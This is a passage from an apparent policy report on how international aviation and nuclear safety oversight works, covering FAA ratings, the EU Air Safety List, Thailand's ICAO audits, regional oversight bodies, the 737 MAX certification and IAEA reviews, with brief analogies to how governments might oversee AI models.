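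Airlines from a country with a Category 2 rating may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add new ones (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). The FAA waits for the country's aviation authority to fix the problems and request a new assessment. An airline that has done nothing wrong can therefore be denied a new route because its government employs too few inspectors, which gives the airline a reason to lobby for more.

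The European Union acts against airlines more directly. In the early 2000s, Europeans died in crashes involving airlines from Egypt, Tunisia, Colombia, Peru and Indonesia. The European Commission considered inadequate oversight by the airlines and national authorities a common factor (Pierobon, 2016). The EU responded with a regulation in December 2005 and published its first Air Safety List in March 2006. The list names airlines that may not fly to, from or within the EU, or may do so only under conditions. *Checking the List* (Werfelman, 2010) reports that by November 2009 the EU had banned all airlines from 15 countries and five individual airlines from elsewhere.

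According to EUbusiness, to get off the list an airline must provide evidence that both it and its national authority can apply international safety standards. Good maintenance records are therefore not enough if the authority that approved them is unreliable. The EU's Air Safety Committee normally meets two or three times a year to consider changes to the list.

The European Commission's *Evaluations show EU aviation safety legislation on the right track* (2019) called the list a strong incentive for other countries to improve. But the Commission was judging its own policy, and some countries have stayed on the list for years. The EU banned all Armenian airlines in June 2020, and the Commission was still discussing Armenian oversight with the country's authority in April 2025. A ban protects European passengers whether or not the banned country reforms, but it can shrink the airlines whose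 fees and taxes might have paid for inspectors.

The FAA's reach has limits too. According to a later FAA notice, in 2013 the agency stopped listing countries that had gone four years without flights to the United States or joint services with American airlines, and whose authorities had little contact with it. A country has little to lose from a poor rating if none of its airlines wants to serve the United States. Other governments can still consult both lists for free. An official in a small country that can't assess Armenian oversight can see what the EU concluded and refuse an Armenian airline on that basis.

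### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

Thailand went through nearly every part of this system in ten years. After an audit in January 2015, its effective implementation (EI) score was 33.53%, about half the world average, and ICAO red-flagged the country for a Significant Safety Concern. (Reuters reports one such concern, but Asian Aviation reports 33.) ICAO was worried about gaps in Thai aviation law, particularly in the authority's power to enforce technical and safety rules, according to The Nation's *FAA upgrades Thailand to CAT1, Clears Thai Airlines for US flights*.

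Later in 2015 the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2. It cited a shortage of technical officers and problems with certification for carrying hazardous goods, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). Thai airlines could no longer launch or expand services to the United States, either with their own aircraft or through joint ticketing.

| Date | What happened | EI |
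|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | ICAO audit | 33.53% |
| September 2017 | ICAO removes the red flag | 41.11% |
| May 2019 | Score after further corrections | 65.83% |
| September 2021 | Off-site check of accident investigation | 66.08% |
| January 2022 | ICAO changes its questions | 61.60% |
| August–September 2025 | Full audit, preliminary result | 91.35% |

ICAO removed Thailand's red flag when the country's audit score was still only 41%, so the removal was not proof of good oversight.

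The last figure in the table isn't fully comparable with the others because it covers only the areas for which the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT) is responsible. *Thailand scores high in ICAO aviation safety audit* (The Bangladesh Monitor, 2025) does not list accident investigation among them. Investigation is the weakest area worldwide, with an average of 56%, so leaving it out probably raises the figure. A Thai paper published by ICAO reports scores of 100% on legislation and organisation, and 84.62% on aerodromes. Even allowing for the omission, Thailand has improved substantially from 33%.

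The US rating took longer to recover. The FAA began a reassessment in November 2024 and made 36 findings for Thailand to correct, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025), although The Nation dates the same number of findings to the 2015 downgrade. The FAA restored Category 1 on 22 April 2025, more than seven years after ICAO removed the red flag.

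The downgrade had a limited effect on Thai flights to the United States. ch-aviation (2025) reports that Thai Airways had ended its loss-making US service shortly before the downgrade and had no immediate plans to resume it when the rating was restored. The downgrade may have done more damage to Thai airlines' routes within Asia. The Thai government's *Thailand's Aviation Authority Achieves Major Milestones in 2025* credits the restored rating with helping Thai airlines expand to South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong. The government has an interest in making the rating sound important, but if its account is right, other governments and airports treat an American judgement as information about safety and act on it.

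It is hard to tell which pressure did most to raise Thailand's score. The score rose by almost 25 points between September 2017 and May 2019, after the red flag had gone but while the FAA's restriction remained, so ICAO's public warning can't have been the only motive. The final jump came before an audit for which Thailand had prepared thoroughly. Thailand (2026) later presented a paper to Asia-Pacific aviation officials on how its preparation had raised the score. As in Nigeria, some of the gain may have come from presenting evidence better rather than from better oversight.

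### Pakistan's pilot licences

Pakistan's score did not reflect the pilot licensing problems that became public in 2020. That June, a month after a Pakistan International Airlines jet crashed in Karachi, the aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 active pilots had not sat their own licence exams. Later checks cleared many of them, but Pakistan revoked dozens of licences. Within weeks of his statement, the EU's aviation safety agency suspended the airline's permission to fly to Europe, and the FAA moved Pakistan to Category 2.

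ICAO's report for 2020 nevertheless placed Pakistan among 46 countries that had implemented more than 75% of safety standards, according to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan achieves 75% aviation safety score* (2021). Pakistan's score was well above the world average and more than double Thailand's 2015 score. It probably predates the scandal, since the accident figures in the report were for 2019.

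Auditing records is a poor way to find this kind of fraud. Auditors can check that a licensing office has secure exam procedures and that each pilot's file contains a pass, but the file looks the same if someone else sat the exam. To catch this, an inspector has to compare the file with something the licensing office didn't produce, such as a roster showing that the pilot was flying on the day of the exam. Records of AI safety tests have the same weakness when the developer that wants the pass also keeps the records.

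ICAO's auditors may have caught the problem, since a score of 75% leaves a quarter of the questions unsatisfied, and some of those may have concerned pilot licensing. But the overall score would have misled anyone who used it to decide whether to trust a Pakistani licence, because that depends on whether the licensing office was honest.

ICAO has since tried to make its auditors look beyond paperwork. In 2026 it trained more than 110 of them to use new questions on safety management, with exercises in distinguishing processes that exist only formally from those that people actually use. The questions took effect on 1 August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the training works.

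### Strong states judging weaker ones

A Thai airline that wants to open a route to Los Angeles depends on American inspectors' opinion of Thai inspectors. American airlines face no Thai test that could cost them nearly as much. The United States and the EU can impose such tests because foreign airlines want access to their passengers. The countries being tested may suspect other motives besides safety, since a ban or a freeze on new routes also protects American and European airlines from competition, and a government could use one to punish a country it dislikes.

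The FAA can reply that its categories are based on ICAO standards, which the weaker states have also accepted. ICAO audits the United States and EU members with the same protocol questions as everyone else. The FAA has also given friendly governments poor ratings. It had Israel, a close American ally, in Category 2 before restoring its rating, according to International Airport Review's *FAA upgrades Israel's aviation safety rating to Category 1*. In May 2021 it downgraded Mexico, a neighbour and major trading partner, which also hurt American airlines because they had to stop selling tickets under their own names on Mexican airlines' flights.

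The FAA then sent safety experts to help Mexico several times over two years before restoring its Category 1 rating, according to the agency's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status*. This help makes it less likely that the rating was simply a barrier to competition, though Mexico still had to satisfy the agency that had downgraded it.

The reply is stronger on the choice of standard than on who applies it. ICAO lifted its safety concern about Thailand in 2017, but the FAA kept its own restriction until 2025, which shows that a favourable ICAO decision doesn't oblige the FAA to change its own. The delay isn't evidence of bias, because Thailand's score was still low in 2017 and the FAA expects a country to ask for reassessment when it is ready. If the few governments that can test frontier AI models began to rate other governments' oversight, perhaps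 using access to their own markets as leverage, they would face the same objection and have no equivalent of ICAO's agreed standards to answer it.

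## How aviation authorities rely on each other's expertise

Thai airlines needed American approval to add flights to the United States. More basically, Thailand, like most countries, depends on foreign authorities to certify airliners that its own authority could not. Only a few authorities, including those of the United States, the European Union, Canada, Brazil and China, have the engineers to judge the design of a large passenger jet. The others rely on that judgement and do the work that has to be done locally.

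### From the design to the aircraft

The state of design is the country whose authority certifies an aircraft type and is responsible for its continuing airworthiness. The manufacturer applies to that authority for a type certificate, which approves the design and not any particular aircraft. The two agree on which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show compliance. The manufacturer then supplies analyses and test results. The authority checks some of these itself and leaves the rest to people it has approved.

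An aviation authority can validate a foreign type certificate by reviewing the design against its own rules and then issuing its own approval. The review usually concentrates on new features and on points where the two sets of rules differ. It takes fewer engineers than the original certification, but still requires some. Many smaller authorities skip this review and accept a type certificate from the FAA or the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA).

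Each aircraft also needs its own certificate of airworthiness from the state of registry, the country where it is registered. That state has to make sure the aircraft matches the approved design and is properly maintained. It needs competent inspectors for this, but they don't have to know how to design an aircraft.

Article 33 of the Convention on International Civil Aviation obliges member states to recognise airworthiness certificates and crew licences issued by the state where an aircraft is registered, provided that state's requirements meet or exceed ICAO's minimum standards. French officials therefore don't assess a Kenyan airliner's airworthiness from scratch when it lands in Paris, though they have grounds to refuse recognition if they doubt that Kenya applies the standards. But Article 33 covers certificates for individual aircraft, not designs, so it doesn't oblige Kenya to register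 a new Boeing model just because the FAA has certified the design.

Leasing complicates this arrangement, because an airline may fly an aircraft registered on another continent. Article 83 bis, in force since 1997, lets the state of registry transfer some of its duties to the state where the airline is based, whose inspectors can reach the aircraft. But ICAO reports that most states that have ratified the article have not changed their laws to recognise certificates issued under such a transfer, have transfer agreements with legal defects, or both. These problems can make it unclear which government should inspect the aircraft.

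Under ICAO's airworthiness standards, a state that registers an aircraft type for the first time notifies the state of design, which must then send it any mandatory safety instructions for that type. The state of registry must also pass on reports of faults to the state of design. A country with two aircraft of a type can thus learn from problems on hundreds of others. No treaty gives a ministry that uses an AI model a comparable right to hear about faults found elsewhere.

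### Sharing inspectors in East Africa

The local jobs still require specialists in many subjects, and a country with two or three airlines may not have enough work for an expert in each. Some states therefore pool inspectors and oversight tasks in a regional safety oversight organization.

Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda founded the East African Community's Civil Aviation Safety and Security Oversight Agency (CASSOA) in 2007. Burundi, Rwanda, South Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Somalia have since joined, according to Mweni's (2025) *Overview of the East African Civil Aviation Safety and Security Oversight Agency*. CASSOA had 12 staff on its eighth anniversary. The head of each national aviation authority sits on its board with an expert from the same country, so the authorities direct the agency that advises them.

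CASSOA drafts model laws, regulations and inspectors' guidance for its members to adopt. It also sends experts, some borrowed from other members, to look for gaps, help with routine oversight and run mock audits before ICAO's audits. Members share computer systems and a common set of licence examinations. CASSOA does not license pilots or certify airlines, but as of April 2025 it planned to begin helping with certification and licensing within three years.

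The members' aviation authorities provide most of CASSOA's money. According to The New Times' *Shortage of funds hinders regional civil aviation body operations*, the agency's budget was $2.2 million a year when it had five members, an average of $440,000 per member, and its director said the budget was too small. Mweni lists late contributions among the agency's main problems, along with high staff turnover, difficulty sharing safety data and political sensitivities about sovereignty. CASSOA is working on a funding formula based on each country's GDP.

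CASSOA aims to raise every member's score in ICAO's audits above the world average, which CASSOA's *Annual Report 2021/2022* (2023) put at 65%. In South Sudan, one of the few countries ICAO has never audited, CASSOA has helped the government complete an aviation act and regulations, and has since started on guidance for inspectors and on-the-job training.

It is hard to say how much such bodies have contributed to better audit scores. *Follow-up Study for the Development and Implementation of a Strategic Plan* (Konzali, Foillard and Zizi, 2025), a draft funded by the European Union, partly credits Africa's regional organizations for a decade of improvement. But other aid programmes were working in the same countries, often without much coordination, and the study does not separate their effects.

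Konzali and colleagues also found that some governments help draft common rules but then don't adopt them. This undermines the pooling, because an inspector trained on the common rules can't simply apply them in a country that has kept different ones. Some regional bodies have only one expert in most of the subjects they cover, and can't do that work when that person leaves. Others borrow so many experts from their members that national authorities feel they are giving more help than they receive.

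### Pacific inspectors and foreign money

The Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO), based in Vanuatu, carries out audits and inspections for its members. In 2024 PASO provided 568 days of regulatory oversight, or about 57 for each of the ten island states it serves. That isn't much time to oversee a country's airlines, airports and security for a year, though national staff also do some of the work.

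New Zealand has helped to fund the Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) since 2016 and recently granted another NZ$3.6 million for two years, according to PASO's *Latest News*. The World Bank (2018) has supported it too. The founders had to bring in experienced staff from richer countries, and the Asian Development Bank's assessment, *Establishment of the Pacific Aviation Safety Office Project (Pacific Region)*, warned that building regional expertise would take many years. Pooling lets several governments share the cost of an expert, but the expert still has to be trained somewhere. A regional AI evaluator would start with the same problem.

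ICAO (2026) concluded in a paper for a conference of aviation directors that most small Pacific states are unlikely ever to sustain a full national oversight system, and that a stronger Pacific Aviation Safety Office (PASO) is the most practical alternative. Fiji and Papua New Guinea have made significant progress, but most of the others remain below the world average. PASO itself lacks secure funding, and ICAO considers it no better able than most of its members to send people to the meetings and courses that would keep their knowledge current. An amended treaty that would help PASO take on delegated work does not yet have enough ratifications to enter into force.

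### Delegating the work but not the responsibility

A state may delegate oversight tasks to a regional organization, another state or even a trade association. Under ICAO's rule, the state remains responsible for safety oversight whatever it delegates. It also needs enough staff of its own to deal with the outside body and process the information it sends.

The skill a state needs depends on how much of the work it delegates. ICAO's *Global Aviation Safety Oversight System (GASOS) Concept of Operations* (2018) distinguishes three levels of delegation. At Level 1, the outside body advises and coordinates, as CASSOA does. At Level 2, it helps with operational work such as inspections, but the national authority makes the final decision and must be able to review the report it bases that decision on. At Level 3, the outside body issues certificates itself.

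Suppose a regional inspector reports to a small country's aviation authority that an airline's maintenance records are incomplete. Someone at the authority has to decide whether the gaps are clerical or serious enough to ground an aircraft, and then make the airline act. If nobody there understands the report, the authority can only sign it or ignore it. Nuclear regulators use the term "informed customer" for a body that buys in expertise but keeps the ability to understand and act on it.

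Level 3 delegation also depends on whether other countries accept the result. In May 2024, the FAA (2024) proposed recognising airline certificates that a regional organization issues on a state's behalf. Under ICAO's rule, the state would remain responsible for overseeing the airline.

### How ICAO assesses regional organizations

A government that relies on a regional body needs some reason to think the body is competent. In its 2018 plan, ICAO proposed to recognise such bodies formally. A body would apply to perform certain tasks, ICAO would assess it using a version of its audit questions for states, and successful applicants would receive a certificate and a listing in a public directory. ICAO could later suspend or withdraw recognition. National authorities could also apply, so a strong authority might gain recognition to work for weaker states. Governments would have an incentive to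 use recognised bodies, since ICAO would then narrow its audits of those governments.

ICAO's Council approved the system in 2019, but only for the first two levels of delegation, according to ICAO's *Implementation Support*. Over the next four years ICAO replaced recognition with an assessment score. In 2024 it renamed the scheme the RSOO and RAIO Assessment Programme, after the regional oversight and accident investigation organizations it covers. A minister could have relied on a certificate from ICAO that a body was fit for a task, but now has to decide what score is sufficient.

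The programme is voluntary. An assessment follows much the same steps as an audit of a state, except that ICAO issues the score only once the body has sufficiently addressed any findings. The assessed body is meant to cover the cost, and ICAO's plan for the Pacific budgets $150,000 for a review of PASO. ICAO intends to simplify the fees so that more bodies can take part. For now, the cost and the prospect of findings both give a weak organization with little money reason to stay away.

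Few regional organisations have taken part in ICAO's assessments. Before the pandemic, ICAO ran pilot assessments of PASO, West Africa's BAGASOO and a Central American agency. Its July 2026 newsletter mentions only one completed assessment under the revised programme, that of CASSOA in October 2024. A group of African and Malagasy authorities was due to be assessed by the end of 2026, and PASO has agreed to another assessment in 2027.

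ICAO's assessment of CASSOA was also narrow. It covered only the agency's general organisation and airworthiness work, and only the five critical elements that concern setting up an oversight system. According to Mweni, ICAO found a strong organisation and solid regulations but wanted improvements in technical training, coordination among members, resources and quality control. A government considering asking CASSOA to inspect its airlines would learn little from the assessment about how well CASSOA would inspect them.

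### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

All these arrangements assume that the state of design has judged the design well. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta. On 10 March 2019, another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa. The two accidents killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017, and authorities around the world had relied on its work.

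Investigators traced both crashes to software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved a control surface on the tail to push the aircraft's nose down. A faulty sensor made the software respond as if the nose were too high. The FAA (2021) later reviewed safety issues including the software's reliance on a single sensor and its ability to activate repeatedly.

The FAA left much of the 737 Max's certification to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. By 2016 they were responsible for 87% of it, including the plans that covered MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the arrangement did not ensure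 that the Boeing employees were independent enough.

After the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA invited specialists from nine other aviation authorities, including those of China, Indonesia, Brazil and the European Union, to examine the certification of the flight controls alongside its own staff and NASA's. They spent two weeks reviewing documents held by Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) explains how the FAA could certify a system it didn't understand.

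Boeing first designed the MAX's version of MCAS for certain high-speed manoeuvres. During flight testing it extended the system to low speeds but did not update the certification plans or some of the safety documents. Descriptions of the system were scattered across several documents, and Boeing's analysis of possible failures reached the FAA too late to influence the design. Boeing also removed information about MCAS from the draft pilot manual. The FAA board that decided what training pilots needed was therefore not fully aware of the system.

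Boeing also assumed in its safety case that pilots would recognise a malfunction in one second and respond within another three. MCAS moved the tail surface by 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily correct. If a crew took eight seconds, the surface would move twice as far. The reviewers found no studies to support the FAA guidance behind the four-second figure, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the problem.

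The reviewers objected to how little the FAA could check, not to delegation itself, which most aviation authorities practise. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists, and some of them had limited experience of key technical aspects of the MAX. The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. They believed that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, the engineers would probably have demanded further analysis, which would probably have revealed the danger.

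Yet the inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Because the MAX was a new version of an older aircraft, the process focused on the parts that had changed and those affected by the changes. The sensor had not changed, so the process did not require anyone to examine how a sensor fault would affect the new software.

The authorities that validated the 737 MAX were in a worse position than the FAA because they started from the FAA's certificate and largely from the same documents, which the reviewers judged insufficient to show even FAA staff how MCAS worked. Brazil's own review did list MCAS among the differences that pilots had to learn about, but it did not discover that Boeing had underestimated the risk. When several approvals are based on the same flawed analysis, the later ones add little to the first. For the same reason, a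 government should be wary if three foreign institutes endorse an AI model after reading the same company report.

### Who grounded the aircraft

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond if the tail surface moved by itself. Other countries followed the FAA and let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018 the FAA estimated internally that, without a fix, the 737 MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. A committee of the US House of Representatives made this estimate public a year later.

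The second crash broke the usual pattern, and the state of design was among the last to act:

| March 2019 | Who acted |
|---|---|
| 11 March | China, then Indonesia |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia and Malaysia, followed by the United Kingdom and the European Union |
| 13 March | Canada, then the United States |

On 12 March the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It reversed its position the next day, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite tracking data. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* later called the international review a blow to the FAA's long-standing leadership among aviation authorities.

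Singapore and Malaysia have never certified a large airliner, but they were able to suspend Boeing 737 MAX flights without finding the fault in MCAS, the aircraft's flight-control software. Two nearly new aircraft of that model had crashed soon after take-off within five months, and China's authority cited those similarities when it grounded its fleet. A state can ground aircraft on its own register and keep foreign ones out of its airspace. An unnecessary grounding costs airlines money and disrupts passengers' travel, but it doesn't kill anyone.

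This is encouraging for governments without AI expertise, with two reservations. First, the countries that acted later were partly following the earlier ones, so the number of bans doesn't show how many authorities reached their own conclusion. Second, authorities didn't need expertise to act because the MAX had already crashed twice. Before the first crash, an authority without engineers had no particular reason to refuse the plane, and harm from an AI model may be much harder to see than a crash.

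### Letting it fly again

Lifting the ban took more expertise than imposing it, because someone had to judge whether Boeing's new software was safe. The FAA cleared the MAX in November 2020. EASA insisted on approving the design changes itself, reviewed the flight controls more broadly than the changes alone required, and flew its own tests before clearing the aircraft in January 2021. Canada also did its own review and added requirements. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until 2023.

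Australia, by contrast, accepted the FAA's conditions in February 2021. Smaller authorities could do the same with more confidence than in 2017, because European and Canadian engineers had since examined the new software themselves. The smaller authorities still relied on outside expertise, but it no longer came only from one authority and the company it oversaw.

Validation has since become more demanding. EASA's head, Patrick Ky, told European lawmakers in 2021 that the agency would scrutinise American designs more independently. A US law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA more control over the company employees who act for it. Other changes have been slower, and the Department of Transportation's inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule on modified designs,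 which the FAA used to approve the MAX as a version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967.

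## How the IAEA builds and reviews nuclear regulators

A country without engineers who could certify an airliner can still run an airline, because it can accept a certificate from the FAA or EASA. A country that buys a reactor can choose a design that an experienced foreign regulator has already licensed, as many newcomers want to do, but its own regulator still has to license the plant and inspect it for decades. The IAEA therefore helps governments create nuclear regulators and also reviews existing ones.

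Around 30 newcomer countries were considering or moving towards nuclear power in August 2024, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA's updated Milestones for nuclear-curious nations include a focus on SMRs* (2024). The IAEA guides them through its Milestones approach, which it first published in 2007 and has revised twice.

### Three phases and nineteen issues

The approach divides a country's preparations into three phases, each ending at a milestone. In Phase 1 the government studies what nuclear power would commit it to, so it can make an informed decision. In Phase 2 it passes laws, sets up the main organisations and gets ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract. In Phase 3 the country builds its first plant and prepares to operate it.

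The IAEA expects the whole path to take at least 10 to 15 years, and says in its 2020 safety guide for newcomers that this assumes optimum conditions. The guide gives average durations of one to three years for Phase 1, three to seven for Phase 2 and seven to ten for Phase 3, which add up to 11 to 20 years. Small modular reactors may be quicker to build, but that would leave the regulator less time to prepare.

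In each phase the government works through the same nineteen "infrastructure issues". Seven concern the state and its institutions: national position, management, funding and financing, legal framework, regulatory framework, human resources and stakeholder engagement. Six concern protection: nuclear safety, radiation protection, environmental protection, emergency preparedness, nuclear security and safeguards. The other six concern the plant and its supplies: the electrical grid, the site, the fuel cycle, radioactive waste, industrial involvement and procurement. One body, often a steering committee drawn from several ministries and agencies, coordinates the work.

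A country has to do more on each issue with each phase. For the regulatory framework, it needs only a plan at the end of Phase 1 but a working regulator by the end of Phase 2.

| Stage | What the country needs from its regulator |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 | A plan for an independent regulator and likely candidates for its senior posts |
| Early Phase 2 | A regulator with legal powers, which starts to hire staff and write rules |
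| End of Phase 2 | Enough competent staff to approve a site, review a reactor design and oversee construction |
| Early Phase 3 | Complete rules for construction, and a decision on the construction licence |
| Before fuel arrives | Staff and equipment for emergencies |
| End of Phase 3 | A decision on the operating licence, and inspectors trained for an operating plant |

The regulator should be able to judge a reactor before the country signs a contract for one. It should also write any rules that could affect the choice of technology early enough for the buyer to include them in negotiations. The IAEA acknowledges that regulators in some countries have lagged behind the rest of the programme. Governments that adopt AI models before they employ anyone who can assess them have reversed the recommended order.

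The IAEA's guidance calls for "sufficient competent staff" at each stage. *Staffing, Training, and Technical Support for Startup of a Nuclear Safety Regulatory Program*, IRDP's guide for new regulators, estimates that a country needs about 40 regulatory staff to license its first reactor and about 30 more when it starts to license a second. The guide suggests hiring at least five people a year. At five a year, a new agency would need eight years to reach 40, longer than the average Phase 2, so it would have to hire faster, bring in outside experts or build on an office that already regulates medical and industrial radiation.

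Besides having enough staff, the regulator must be "effectively independent", meaning that neither politicians nor the organisations promoting nuclear power can put undue pressure on its decisions. The IAEA allows the regulator to take part in the national programme's coordinating committee, provided it stays independent.

### The infrastructure review

A newcomer can ask the agency to check its preparations through an Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review. *Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review (INIR)*, the IAEA's study of the first ten years of these reviews, explains the procedure. The government writes to the agency and names the phase it wants reviewed. Eight to twelve months before the visit, it evaluates itself on all nineteen issues against a list of conditions for that phase. IAEA staff check whether the self-evaluation is supported by enough evidence, and may send a support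 team if the evaluation needs considerable improvement. A preparatory visit five to eight months before the main one settles the agenda and the make-up of the review team.

The main team usually has eight to eleven members, drawn from IAEA staff and outside experts. Members should have at least 15 years' experience in one or more of the nineteen issues. They interview officials from the ministries, the regulator and the future plant operator, mainly about points that are unclear in the documents. Before leaving, they give the government a draft report with recommendations and suggestions. A follow-up team should return 18 to 30 months after the main visit to check progress.

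The team relies heavily on the self-evaluation because it can spend only a little time on each issue. The agency has found that some governments claim to meet a condition without offering evidence, and that others cite a law as proof that something happens in practice. A nuclear law may require the regulator to inspect, for example, but reviewers also want to see recruitment plans, training programmes and finished regulations. ICAO has the same difficulty with aviation authorities whose documents are better than their inspections.

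Governments ask for these reviews for two reasons. Some invite the team early, knowing that they don't yet meet all the conditions, and use its findings to plan their work. Others wait until they have finished most of the work and want confirmation that they are ready for the next phase. Governments that wait have more to lose from a critical report, so they have less reason to volunteer their problems.

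After the visit, the government draws up an action plan, which the agency uses as the basis for its assistance. A typical support team for one country has 15 to 20 IAEA staff. The agency therefore helps build the system that its next team will assess, much as ICAO coached Nigeria before its validation mission. The IAEA also has a statutory role in expanding atomic energy's contribution to peace, health and prosperity, so it isn't neutral about whether newcomers succeed.

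### What ten years of infrastructure reviews found

Between 2009 and April 2020 the agency carried out 30 infrastructure missions to 21 countries, including follow-up visits and two Phase 3 pilot missions, to the United Arab Emirates and Belarus. The ten-year study describes how common each problem was with words such as "most" and "several" instead of counts, so it supports only a rough ranking. Staffing and public communication came up in every Phase 2 mission.

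| Issue | Common finding in Phase 2 | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources | The main organisations needed more work on staffing and training | All missions |
| Stakeholder involvement | The main organisations needed better plans for dealing with the public | All missions |
| Nuclear safety | The regulator and operator needed more knowledge and competence | Most missions |
| Legal framework | The law needed to do more to establish an independent regulator | Most countries |
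| Regulatory framework | The country still had to ensure that its regulator was independent, competent and well resourced | Many countries |
| Regulatory framework | The regulator had not finished the rules and guides for Phase 3 | Several countries |
| Funding | The regulator lacked settled funding for licensing and inspection | Several countries |

By contrast, most Phase 2 countries met the agency's expectations on safeguards, where the main job is to account for nuclear material. They found it harder to create an organisation able to judge whether a reactor is safe. This fits the distinction between counting material and judging capability, but safeguards work is also much smaller at first, when the agency says one or two people may be enough.

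Reviewers found that in several countries the plant project was moving ahead before the necessary institutions were in place. They also told regulators to speed up recruitment and training so that they would be ready to license a plant. A company can negotiate a construction contract while parliament is still debating the nuclear law, which creates pressure to approve a plant that the regulator isn't ready to assess. In the study, the agency mentions the risk of delays and extra cost, but a rushed licence would be worse.

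Some regulators had also misunderstood independence. They were so anxious to keep their distance from the future operator that the two hardly communicated. A regulator needs to question the operator often and in detail, and can do so without giving up its right to refuse a licence.

It is hard to tell how much the reviews changed. The agency says that a country requesting a review commits to every step, including the follow-up. But of the 18 main missions carried out from 2009 to 2017, only five had led to a follow-up visit by April 2020. A few of the other countries went on to a review of the next phase, where the agency could also check their progress. Among the countries that hosted a follow-up, some had completed their actions and others had left recommendations unaddressed, mostly because politicians had delayed decisions about the nuclear programme.

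### The regulatory review

The Integrated Regulatory Review Service is for countries that already have a regulator, whether it oversees dozens of reactors or only hospital X-ray machines. The IAEA started the service in 2006 and had carried out 149 missions by the end of 2024, according to its *IRRS home*.

A government usually applies two or three years in advance. It then uses the IAEA's questionnaires and software to assess its own laws and regulatory work against the agency's safety standards, which generally takes more than nine months. The agency has cut the number of questions by 75% to make the self-assessment more efficient, according to IAEA's *IRRS Workshop Highlights the Importance of Continuing to Enhance Regulatory Safety Oversight*. Two months before the visit, the country must send its answers, supporting documents and first action plan, all in English.

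A mission typically involves 12 to 21 experts and lasts 9 to 15 days. A senior foreign regulator leads the team, and most of the other members also work for regulators outside the host country. The agency picks them in consultation with the host to avoid conflicts of interest. At least half should have taken part in an earlier mission, as reviewers or hosts.

The team examines how the regulator writes and enforces rules, grants licences, assesses safety and carries out inspections. It also reviews the regulator's staffing, legal position and emergency preparations. Members read documents, interview officials and accompany the regulator's staff to regulated sites to watch them work. They may discover that inspectors don't follow a well-written manual, which they couldn't learn by reading it.

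The reviewers issue a recommendation where the country falls short of an IAEA safety requirement, and a suggestion where a change would help but isn't needed to meet the requirements. They also record good practices for other countries to copy. The country checks the draft report for factual errors and later receives the final version, which the IAEA encourages it to publish. A follow-up mission should come two to four years after the first.

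Thailand has used both review services without having built a nuclear power station. It hosted an infrastructure review in 2010 and arranged a regulatory review for February 2025. Its regulator, the Office of Atoms for Peace, began the regulatory review with an information meeting to explain the mission, discuss its scope and introduce the self-assessment. This kind of review is useful to a country without nuclear power because its hospitals, factories and laboratories use radiation.

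In IAEA reviews from 2018 to 2022, regulators' staffing and competence were among the ten areas that drew the most recommendations and suggestions. The others included regulations, licensing procedures, inspection programmes and radioactive waste. The reviews covered experienced nuclear countries as well as newcomers, so a shortage of skilled staff is not only a problem for newcomers.

Follow-up teams in the same period checked 669 earlier recommendations and suggestions and closed just under 85% of them, with rates ranging from 50% to 98% between countries. Many of the roughly 100 items left open concerned nuclear laws, the regulator's funding and staff, or its technical competence. A regulator can rewrite its inspection manual itself, but it needs parliament to change the law and usually the finance ministry to raise salaries. The overall rate is encouraging, though it covers only countries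 that invited a team back.

### How the reviews differ from an ICAO audit

| | ICAO audit | Infrastructure review | Regulatory review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Usually ICAO, partly on the basis of risk | The country | The country |
| Who carries it out | Auditors, many from national authorities | IAEA staff and outside experts | Mainly regulators from other countries |
| Basis | Standard questions | Conditions for each phase | IAEA safety standards |
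| Result | Findings and a percentage score | Recommendations and suggestions | Recommendations and suggestions |
| Published score | Yes | No | No |

ICAO's auditors are often peers too, but they assess a state against fixed questions. The nuclear reviewers have more room to discuss why a country does something differently and whether its approach works. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Guidelines for the Preparation and Conduct* (2013), since replaced by a newer edition, explained that there is no absolute measure of how adequate a regulatory system is. A country with many reactors needs a very different regulator from one that has only medical radiation sources.

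That is a good reason not to rank countries by a single percentage. But without a score, outsiders have to read a long report, if the country has published one, and decide how serious its recommendations are. An official with no nuclear background can see that Nigeria's aviation score rose by 21 points, but would struggle to say whether ten recommendations to one nuclear regulator are worse than fifteen to another.

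### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

IAEA safety standards bind the agency and the projects it assists, but not countries in general. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996, turns some of the same principles into legal obligations for the states that join it. Each member must keep its regulator effectively separate from any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy.

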